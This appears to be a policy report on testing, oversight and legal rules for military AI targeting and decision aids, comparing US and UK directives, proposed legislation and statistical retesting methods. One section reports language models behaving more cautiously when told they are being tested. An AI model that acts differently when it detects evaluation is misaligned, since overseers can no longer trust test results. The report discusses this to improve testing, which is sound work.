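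An aid of this kind would need its own access to the sensors. One that used only NORAD's processed output would probably have repeated the error of 1979. Commanders would also have to use the time it saved to check the warning. If they demanded a faster decision instead, the aid would make the crisis more dangerous.

### Commitments to human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, that people will make any decision to launch a nuclear attack. They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

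These commitments are valuable because they rule out handing the final decision to a machine. But people already controlled that decision in 1979 and 1980, and false warnings still sent fighters into the air and crews to their bombers. A state could keep its promise while a language model summarised the warning data, assessed the enemy's intentions and drafted the options. To guard against an error like that of 1979, a commitment would also have to guarantee that the people who decide can see sensor data the model has not interpreted and have time to compare it with the model's output.

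## US rules for human oversight and the proposals to extend them

Outside the nuclear field, the main US policy on human control over the use of force is a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. It covers a missile that picks its own target, but not software that recommends a target to the officer who launches the missile. Such software falls under looser, general rules for AI, which several proposals would tighten.

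### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

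With both kinds, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve every shot. It is more specific about preparation:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources.
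- The armed services must certify that operators have had the right training.
- Lawyers must review the weapon, and engineers must apply the safety standard MIL-STD-882E.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that target equipment rather than people to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

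Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environment, target sets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from what they approved. Before fielding, they must also verify that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and how forces use the weapon. These rules would suit an adaptive decision aid well, because a new set of targets counts as a change even if nobody has edited the code.

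### Why a tool that recommends targets falls outside it

A program that sends a headquarters a ranked list of buildings to attack is not an autonomous weapon system, because it cannot engage anything. It is not a semi-autonomous weapon system either. That definition includes identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising them, but as functions of a weapon system, which the program is not. The directive also excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The same image-recognition model would therefore come under the directive when built into an armed drone but not when run on an analyst's computer.

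The boundary is slightly unclear because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's general dictionary. A platform that passes approved targets straight to launchers is arguably part of a weapon system. Even then, it would probably count as semi-autonomous and not need the senior review, though the duties on testing, training and monitoring would apply.

Extending the directive to decision aids would also raise a problem of definition. The directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. An officer who strikes a school because it is wrongly recorded as a barracks has hit the building he intended to hit. Lawyers could dispute whether that is an unintended engagement, much as engineers could dispute whether it is a mishap under the safety standard, so a rule for decision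 aids would have to mention mistaken identity explicitly.

Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that a revision of the directive was pending in July. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

### The rules that do cover decision aids

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and they apply to decision aids as well as weapons. The directive reprints them:

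- **Responsible:** staff exercise judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
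- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

If the Pentagon applied these principles strictly, "reliable" would require new tests of a decision aid after a supplier replaced its model, and "traceable" would let an officer find out where a target's label came from. But the principles set no maximum error rate and no minimum standard of review, so those running a programme can endorse them without changing much.

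GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published on 14 October 2026, describes a May 2021 memo in which the deputy secretary of defense set out six tenets for what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 lines of work. The tenets mainly stress oversight across the department, verification, real-time monitoring and cooperation with allies, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the memo indicates what the department should do but is not a "department instruction". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 lines of work were still unfinished in April 2026.

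The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasizes speed. It calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines and directs the department to measure what AI contributes to missions. According to GAO, it also clarifies that Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". That addresses restrictions imposed by suppliers, such as those in the dispute with Anthropic, but does not make a model better at distinguishing a school from a barracks. The strategy also directed the Pentagon's chief AI officer to align existing AI policy with it, so the older guidance may change. A presidential order in June 2026 was also meant to speed up adoption.

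Congress has taken a different approach. Under section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, a Pentagon team will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The framework could help because it concerns models rather than weapons, so it might cover a language model inside the Maven Smart System. But a model that passes an assessment on its own can still contribute to a bad strike when it works from an old database and a hurried officer reads the result.

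### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, so the results cover weapons and decision aids together.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Did the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
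| Would anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |

The six projects with identified risks may be no worse than the other four. An office that has found a risk can try to reduce it, while the offices that found none may have safe projects or may not have looked hard enough. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because officials who don't know whether anyone will check a tool's output can't count on noticing when new data makes it less accurate.

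However, all ten offices had taken at least one step to set up governance, and nine had established or begun to establish oversight bodies. Czyz pointed out that some projects were at an early stage, so they may still add the missing requirements.

As GAO cautioned, ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, three answers of "don't know" would be compatible with a department-wide share of about 7% to 65%. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show what the January strategy has changed.

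The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026. These figures don't depend on the survey sample. Officials told GAO that the division, which was being restructured, was unlikely to fill the other seven posts. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also covers the shortfall. There are about 126 known projects for each of the three staff, though the division doesn't oversee every project directly because each part of the department carries out its own share of the work. Still, officials in the survey said better access to people who knew the guidelines would help them follow the rules.

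The council in which different parts of the department discuss Responsible AI also did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four of those parts told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they faced in that period. GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

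### What each proposal would change

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to rewrite Directive 3000.09 to cover decision aids. Each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations of lethal force would have one accountable person in the chain of command. Operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The military would keep logs, and lawyers would review the aid as they review a weapon.

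This is the only proposal aimed directly at tools that recommend targets. Its weakness is that "carefully" could mean anything from a glance at the screen to a new investigation. Careful review could also take a lot of time. If it took ten minutes at each of three stages, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours of work, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. That is feasible for planned strikes, but much harder for targets that appear and disappear within minutes.

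The logs would include the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. This could help investigators, but the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. A model that scores people on their phone records may not write any reasoning. A useful log for such a system would record the data, the score, the threshold, the version of the model and what the reviewer did.

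Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI cites research suggesting that people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps until about seven. One of its main sources is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Five seconds is a very low minimum for targeting, because an analyst may have to judge whether a phone still belongs to the same man, while a driver can look directly at the road. ARI describes the five-second minimum as a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee of it.

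ARI's other proposal might apply to decision aids, although the five-second rule would not. Suppliers would have to show that an AI system is robust and explainable before they won a contract. They would also supply a model card, a document that lists the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system works, its known failures and its unsuitable uses. ARI gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition had learned mainly from data gathered in Afghanistan and proved of little use when US forces tried to follow refugees in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion. A model card could have warned them, but it would go out of date unless the supplier had to revise it with every new model.

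The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4697, is a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June. At first it seems to cover decision aids, because it applies to systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". For those systems, it would require:

- a designated commander who is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed
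- records of the data, the decision logic and the operators' actions
- prompt information for operators about the quality of the data
- a new review after material changes to the algorithms, missions or target sets, unless the system is exempt from review.

But the bill applies these duties only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It also exempts from most of its requirements systems that are not weapons and systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets without further human involvement. A separate tool that ranks buildings for a headquarters would therefore be free of nearly all the requirements. Deleting the exemptions would not change this, because the basic definition would still cover only weapons.

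Parts of the U.S. Senate bill would still apply to decision aids. The Pentagon would have to report to Congress twice a year on significant operational use of any of its AI, including how well human oversight worked and which incidents harmed civilians. People who use or assess military AI would have stronger whistleblower protections. The bill makes it optional, even for weapons, to test whether operators have enough time to judge and reject a recommendation, though this is one of the most important things to test in a decision aid.

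Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control, Oliverio reports. Their testimony supports rules about the time and evidence a reviewer has, rather than rules requiring another signature, but it doesn't settle which of these proposals is best.

### The case against new rules

Delays can lead to deaths. A missile launcher that escapes during a review may fire at a city an hour later, and an army that decides more slowly than its enemy may lose more soldiers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a broader version of this argument in January, when he said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Even ARI accepts that faster decisions are a military advantage.

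This is a good reason not to impose the same minimum time on every target, though it applies much less to buildings than to mobile launchers. It does little to justify rejecting logs, which software can keep without slowing anyone down. Hegseth was speaking about the pace of AI development in general, and a slow committee causes different harm from a ten-minute check before a strike.

Another objection is that commanders already answer for the strikes they order. Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises or operates a weapon it covers to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the 2020 principles keep staff responsible for their use of AI. Naming an accountable person might therefore only add paperwork. The objection is strongest against the U.S. Senate bill because it would designate the highest-ranking officer with authority over the system, who may know nothing about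 why a particular building is on the target list.

It is easier to hold people responsible for specific acts. Public accounts of the Minab strike don't establish who approved it. If an officer had to sign by name to override a warning about old intelligence, investigators would know whom to ask, and the officer would have a reason to read the warning first. But punishment doesn't give a reviewer better information, so accountability can't replace checking the intelligence.

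Tan argues that the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons need only an update. This is a sensible warning against stretching the term "weapon system" to include every program that influences a strike. Doing so would require weapons reviews for translation tools and supply software, leaving the few people who understand the guidelines less time for software that picks out targets. A separate instruction for tools that nominate or rank targets would avoid this problem without changing the definitions of weapons.

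### Which proposal would have mattered

The table applies the main proposals to three failures or reported failures. US rules don't bind Israel, so the Gaza column covers what a similar rule would have done there.

| Proposal | Minab school strike | Reported 20-second checks in Gaza | F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable person | Might have discouraged officers from bypassing warnings | Little effect if superiors had approved the short checks | Little effect, because the order was a misunderstanding |
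| Careful review of each target | Would have helped only if it required new evidence | Would have forbidden them, if enforced | Unlikely to fit such a fast engagement |
| Detailed logs | Would have shown who approved the strike and on what evidence | Would have shown how long reviewers spent | Little effect on the launch |
| Five-second minimum | None | None, since 20 seconds is longer | Might have given the crew a chance to stop the launch, but probably exempt |
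| S. 4697 as introduced | Mainly a later report to Congress | Mainly a later report to lawmakers | Uncertain, because missile defence has a conditional exemption |

The five-second rule fits the F/A-18 case best. The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready without realising that one would fire at once, and even a short pause might have revealed the mistake. ARI uses this shootdown to argue that human supervision can be meaningless. Yet Patriot was defending against what looked like a ballistic missile, so ARI's exemption for time-critical defence would probably have covered it. The rule would not have helped the Tornado's crew either, because five guaranteed seconds would not have given the Patriot crew the independent information it lacked. ARI puts the time available in that case at under ten seconds, while the British inquiry put it at about a minute.

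The proposal for careful review comes closest to addressing what happened at Minab, but it would have to require new evidence, such as a comparison of recent and older images, because staff had already revalidated the school several times. None of the proposals is that specific.

Logs are the easiest of these measures to justify, even though they would probably not have saved anyone at Minab on the first day of the war. They take little time and would help investigators find the same fault in other targets before the next strike. They would also let the military measure how often reviewers reject bad recommendations.

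The reported changes to Lavender's threshold need a different rule. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new review when an autonomous weapon's target set changes substantially, and that requirement is a suitable model. If it also covered decision aids, lowering a threshold or broadening the definition of "militant" would be a reason to stop and test again.

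## Testing a decision aid that changes after approval

A rule that requires a new test after every important change is useful only if the test is good. Evaluators of a decision aid need to measure how often the software is wrong, how often people using it make the wrong decision in the time they will really have, and whether either error rate differs after a change.

An update can make an aid more accurate and still lead to worse decisions. Suppose an aid errs in 10% of cases, and reviewers accept 40% of its wrong advice and reject 5% of its right advice. The combined error rate is 8.5%. An update then halves the aid's errors to 5%, but the remaining errors look more plausible, so reviewers accept 95% of them while still rejecting 5% of the right advice. The combined error rate rises to 9.5%, although a test of the software alone would show a large improvement. CNAS (2025), a US think tank,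 makes the general point that technical measures of a system may not match its performance in operations.

### The British directive

The main British policy is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It explicitly covers decision aids, including software that develops courses of action, allocates tasks or plans logistics. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

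Developers must keep three datasets apart. They train the model on the first and check their own progress on the second. A separate team uses the third to verify the result. The teams must show that the AI works in all the conditions in which the military will use it, including realistic unusual cases. They must involve users in testing, and they need more confidence in the results when the risk of failure is higher.

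Any update to the AI requires new tests of both its old and its new behaviour, partly to detect catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one ability while learning another. Users must take part in the tests again after retraining. The team must also show that performance holds up after a substantial change to the system that hosts the AI, such as a new operating system.

Once the aid is in service, staff must monitor its performance and the conditions in which it is used. If it behaves outside acceptable limits, they must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. A Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major defence organisation must ensure that this assurance is in place. The organisation's board must also send the ministry's second most senior civil servant a yearly statement with auditable evidence. According to UK Defence Journal, every major organisation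 had appointed such an officer by 2025.

JSP 936 is weaker on some of the points that matter most for decision aids. It only recommends that teams identify what other information an operator has, and that an expert double-check the output when a decision is risky. Teams that can't meet a requirement may depart from it if they assess and manage the added risk. The cover note describes the document as in many respects "the aiming point or ideal end state", so it shows what the ministry wants but isn't evidence of what its teams do.

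### The American manual

The closest US equivalent is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It deals mainly with operational testing, in which the government tries out a system under realistic conditions. The program manager must give testers access to the training data and the technical details of the model. An operational test agency then evaluates the system, partly on cases the developers have never seen. It also assesses whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour.

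The program manager also writes the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. This is more flexible than the British rule, because a trivial update does not have to lead to a full trial. But it leaves much of the decision about whether to retest to an official who is also under pressure to deliver on time.

The manual doesn't cover generative AI, which includes large language models, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense plans to add both when test procedures mature. So the manual had no procedure for testers to follow when the Pentagon replaced Claude in the Maven Smart System. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers tests during development, also leaves problems specific to generative AI to later editions.

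| | JSP 936 (UK) | Manual 5000.101 (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks independently | A verification team separate from the developers | An operational test agency |
| Test data | Separate from the training data, and from a separate source where possible | Includes a set withheld from the developers |
| Role of users | Take part in tests, including after retraining | Testers assess whether they understand the system and can react to surprises |
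| What triggers a retest | Any update to the AI, or a substantial change to its host system | Criteria set by the program manager |
| Duties in service | Monitor performance and conditions, and withdraw an aid that behaves unacceptably | Monitor the system, detect changes in its data, and support a return to an earlier version |
| Large language models | Covered | Excluded |

Neither document sets a maximum error rate. Neither specifically requires testers to measure the combined error rate in the minutes a reviewer will have, although the American requirement on unexpected behaviour comes close. Both also leave room for argument over whether a new threshold, like those Israeli officers described for Lavender, counts as a change that needs a test.

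### How many trials are enough

Suppose an aid fails with probability *p* each time. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

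| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

To show that an aid fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700.

Software can work through 3,000 images quickly, but human reviewers who spend ten minutes on each trial would need 500 hours. That is about a month's work for three people, a modest amount for testing a system that helps choose whom to kill.

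The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 sites are schools next to military bases and the aid gets them all right, its failure rate on such schools could still be as high as 10%. A military that worries about another Minab has to test that kind of site separately and in large numbers.

### Why wartime cases prove less

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Frames of drone video from the same flight are not, because the weather, camera and terrain hardly change within a flight. In the worst case, the aid gets every frame of a flight right or every frame wrong. A test on 3,000 frames from 30 flights then counts as only 30 trials, and the upper bound is 10% instead of 0.1%. Targets whose records come from one neglected database are not independent either.

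The trials must also resemble the cases the aid will face. An enemy changes its vehicles, routes and phones, often because it has worked out what the other side looks for. If a fifth of the cases in a war are of a kind that was missing from the test, the test doesn't measure how the aid handles them, and an aid that almost never failed in testing could still fail in up to about 20% of all cases.

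Finally, testers have to know the right answer, and in war they often don't. A strike can destroy the evidence of who was in a building. If an officer rejects a target, nobody may find out whether the aid was right. Comparing the aid's answers with an analyst's is a poor substitute, since the analyst may have read the same mistaken record. Even in a carefully labelled test set, if 1% of the labels are wrong, testers can't reliably measure a failure rate of 0.1%.

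Recommendations and forecasts are even harder to check. A commander carries out one plan, so nobody sees how the rejected ones would have turned out. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites research finding that few combat models have been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Testers can still measure whether such an aid gets its facts right, breaks a stated constraint or changes its answer when someone rewords the question. These tests are useful, but they don't establish that a recommended plan is good.

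### What an update does to the evidence

The 3,000 clean trials are evidence only about the version that was tested. Engineers who change a line of ordinary code can often work out which functions it affects, but retraining can change a model's output on almost any input. The Department of Defense warns that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from earlier tests. If the updated version passes 300 trials without a failure, testers have shown that its failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is still below 0.1%.

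They can recover much of the lost evidence by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. Wherever both give the same answer, the new version is wrong only if the old one was. Its error rate therefore can't exceed the old error rate plus the share of cases in which the two versions differ:

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of changed answers

Suppose the old version was wrong in less than 0.1% of cases, and the new one gives a different answer for 400 of 100,000 recent images, or 0.4%. Testers can then conclude, without labeling any images, that the new version's error rate is below about 0.5%. If experts check the 400 images and find the new version wrong on 100 of them, the upper limit falls to about 0.2%.

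This method works only if the old error rate holds for the new images, so it can't correct for a change in the enemy's behaviour. It suits labels and scores better than free text from a language model, which can word the same answer in many ways. It also doesn't show whether reviewers can spot the new version's mistakes.

### Freezing, comparing and releasing in stages

The simplest remedy is to freeze a version after approval. The test evidence then still applies to the software that soldiers use, and investigators can reconstruct what it did. But a frozen model keeps its known faults and gets worse as conditions in the war become less like its training data. Freezing the model is also not enough if officers can still change the threshold or the data that feeds it. A frozen copy of Maven would still have read the outdated record on the Minab school.

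Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders prepare their forces to adapt software settings to changes in conditions and risk tolerance. This is reasonable only if testers have tried those settings beforehand. A military could approve a range of thresholds, with a measured error rate for each, and require a new test before anyone uses a threshold outside that range.

Regression tests repeat earlier tests on a new version to catch old faults that have returned and abilities that have been lost. Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed. Suppose an update raises an aid's error rate from 2% to 3%. If testers used different cases for each version, they would need about 3,000 for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With the same cases for both, about 1,200 would be enough if the update introduced errors in 1.5% of cases and fixed them in 0.5%.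 However, regression tests cover only situations that somebody has already thought of, and developers who see the cases too often may tune the model to pass them.

**Staged release.** A new version can first run on live data while only testers see its output. It then goes to one headquarters, and to the others if nothing goes wrong. The first stage is especially valuable because the inputs are current and nobody acts on a mistake, but it doesn't test the reviewers. The second stage does, though a single headquarters may not handle enough cases. If it handles 300 recommendations without a known failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. At the pace of the first month of the Iran war, a 1% failure rate would mean about 130 bad targets a month.

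All of these remedies depend on the military being able to go back to the old version quickly. The American manual includes this among the safeguards for fielded systems. This ability should be a condition of every release, because an army in the middle of a campaign will be reluctant to switch off a tool it cannot replace.

### Monitoring and incident reports

Both regimes call for monitoring the aid while it is in use. Software can compare current inputs with the training data and raise an alarm when, for example, the share of phone records from a new network doubles. This check doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it works even where accuracy cannot be measured.

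A monitor that flags unusual data can miss errors when the data looks normal. If a militant passes his phone to a relative, as reportedly happened in Gaza, the calls may look much the same as before and raise no alarm. Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on the alarm, and commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike. An alarm that automatically suspends the aid's recommendations for the kind of case that triggered it would be harder to ignore, but it would also let an enemy disable the aid by feeding it unusual data.

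Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations. Commanders should set criteria for when and where units may use an aid. Operators should get thorough training, with a formal qualification for those involved in lethal operations. Units should regularly renew their certification to use the aid and share performance data with the people who test it. Each unit should have an officer for responsible AI who documents the aid's flaws and users' mistakes, much as the services already report accidents.

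The recurring certification is the most useful of these for an aid that changes, because it tests the unit and the current version together. It would be more useful if an update also triggered it, because a certification from January provides little evidence about a model installed in March.

Incident reports have a different weakness, because people can report only the errors they discover, and a strike on the wrong house may never be recognised as a mistake. The number of reports therefore can't be used as an error rate, and a unit that reports more errors may simply be checking more carefully. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, trainers could add deliberately wrong recommendations to an exercise. If reviewers accepted 12 of 40, the miss rate would be 30%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 17% and 47%.

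Reports also help only if other people see them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) says the Pentagon does not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing worked. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy. Without such a record, each programme has to learn for itself that it needed the right to test a supplier's next model before installing it.

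### Finding human-machine problems early

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method for finding failures at the design stage, when some are easier to find. Analysts draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each do and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, they ask a fixed set of questions about how often the output is acceptable, whether it changes if the input changes slightly, and whether it gets worse gradually or suddenly in unfamiliar conditions. They then trace the causes and effects of each possible failure.

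Their example is a hypothetical aid that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If small changes in the data keep changing the order, controllers may start to ignore the aid, or follow it without understanding why. A targeting aid could have the same fault, adding a man's name to a list and removing it again as his score moves between 6.9 and 7.1. One remedy is to require a larger change in the score before the output switches.

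The diagram also shows which tests to repeat when the aid is updated. A faster model that gives the same answers may not need a new accuracy trial, but if it produces twice as many recommendations an hour, testers have to repeat the trial with reviewers. Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method but do not report results from a real system, so it is unclear how many failures it would find or miss.

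### Models that behave differently in a test

All of this assumes that an aid behaves the same way in a test as it does in service. Language models may not. Those in Chupilkin's experiment became much less likely to start a war when told that they were being tested. A model might also detect a test without being told, from an unusually tidy scenario or made-up place names.

If a model is more cautious whenever a prompt looks like a test, running more trials won't show how it behaves in service. Even 3,000 trials without a failure only put a limit on how often it fails in tests. The experiment doesn't establish that models conceal anything on purpose, but the size of the difference between behaviour in tests and in service matters more to the tester than the reason for it.

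Testers can make tests look more like real use by including real message formats, incomplete reports and ordinary spelling mistakes. They can also run the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the answers. The best check is the first stage of a staged release, when the model processes live data with no sign that it is being tested. If it recommends force much more often at this stage than in similar laboratory cases, the laboratory results can't be trusted. An image classifier that only labels vehicles is much less likely to have this problem, so the concern is greatest for the models that the American manual leaves out.

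### The cost of slow testing

A decision aid that waits years for approval may be less accurate than a newer version that could have replaced it, and the older version's mistakes can kill soldiers and civilians. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, acts on this view in its January AI strategy, which calls for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate when they slow fielding, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

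American weapons programmes are slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) puts the average time to deliver a first usable version at about 12 years for 79 major programmes, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. But people often blame testing for faults that began earlier. Programmes start with unrealistic plans, and tests then reveal that the system doesn't work as promised.

GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies were not fully consistent with practices that help leading companies develop products quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test in short cycles, use detailed digital copies of the product and collect feedback from users throughout. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of this, but those for its most expensive programmes largely did not. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations,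 agreed partly with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of the 13, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

These findings are mostly about ships, aircraft and missiles, but decision aids are also slow to test when testing begins after the product is finished. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of military AI partly to uncertainty about what testing and assurance involve, which clearer requirements would reduce.

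A 30-day deadline could allow a serious retest, but only if the test cases, their correct answers and a group of trained reviewers were ready before the new model arrived. Testers could then compare the old and new versions in the first week and spend the rest of the month on trials with people. Without that preparation, the deadline leaves time for little more than confirming that the software runs.

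### The cuts to the independent testing office

Preparation of this kind takes staff who know the subject and don't answer to the programme they are testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the main office that oversees such work. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over badly tested weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the fielding of good systems. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

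The office has since regained some posts. Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The number of programmes under its oversight fell from 265 to 173 over the same fiscal year. The average number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose by almost 30%, from about 3.0 before the cuts to 3.8 in January 2026. It would have risen much further if the office had not dropped 92 programmes.

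Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programmes, for programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They think the cuts make it more likely that systems will reach the forces with undocumented shortfalls. Staff have an interest in the size of their office, but lost expertise and missing data are specific problems. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had still offered no analysis to justify the cuts by May 2026.

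These figures don't show how many decision aids the office oversees, and many may never have been on its list. Staff also worried that the armed services could use a faster purchasing route, meant for rapid prototyping and fielding, to avoid some operational tests. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route.

The public can also see less of the results, because by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Those reports would have been one of the few ways for outsiders to learn whether anyone had tested the current version of an aid that changes every few months.

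## The laws of war and international proposals

Test results also matter in law, because a commander who relies on an aid needs good reason to trust it. The existing laws of war do not mention AI, but they apply whatever tools an army uses, and the duties remain with people. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) find that the main uncertainty is how the rules apply, partly because states deliberately wrote them in general terms to suit unpredictable battles.

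The main duties come from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but states widely accept its main precautions as customary law, which binds non-members too.

### Verifying a target when software supplied the evidence

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, considering both military and humanitarian needs. Commanders must use the information they have and any they could reasonably get, and must check whether it is reliable. A headquarters that chooses when to strike has to be more certain than a patrol firing back in an ambush. If the evidence falls below a minimum level of certainty, the commander must presume that the person or building is civilian.

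Sari and Evans apply this to a fictional case from a set of cards on AI ethics that Britain's defence laboratory helped to develop. An aid recommends a time-sensitive strike, the commander orders it, and far too many civilians die because the aid had wrong data on civilian movements or analysed the data wrongly. If nobody expected civilian casualties, the legal question is whether the commander verified the target properly. Sari and Evans see two lawful ways to verify it.

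A commander can let the aid verify a target only if it can meet the legal standard. Someone would first have to turn a phrase like "a high level of certainty" into a score, and there is no agreement on whether it means 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. If the scores are accurate, about 280 of every 1,000 targets that score 0.72 would be mistakes, compared with about 20 of every 1,000 that score 0.98. Staff would also have to keep monitoring the aid's accuracy, and the commander must still consider any other reasonably available information.

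Alternatively, people can review the aid's output. But if they can't tell how the model reached its answer, they may have to gather and reassess all the available intelligence themselves, which largely defeats the purpose of the aid. Sari and Evans write that a commander who does neither might as well flip a coin.

Sari and Evans accept that commanders can rely on other people's tests for general evidence that an aid works. Staff could then use a source that the aid did not use to check the few facts in each case that are most likely to be wrong, such as the date of a satellite image or whether a phone still belongs to the same man. A good test record can't replace this check, because an aid that is right about 98% of buildings may still be wrong about the one in question.

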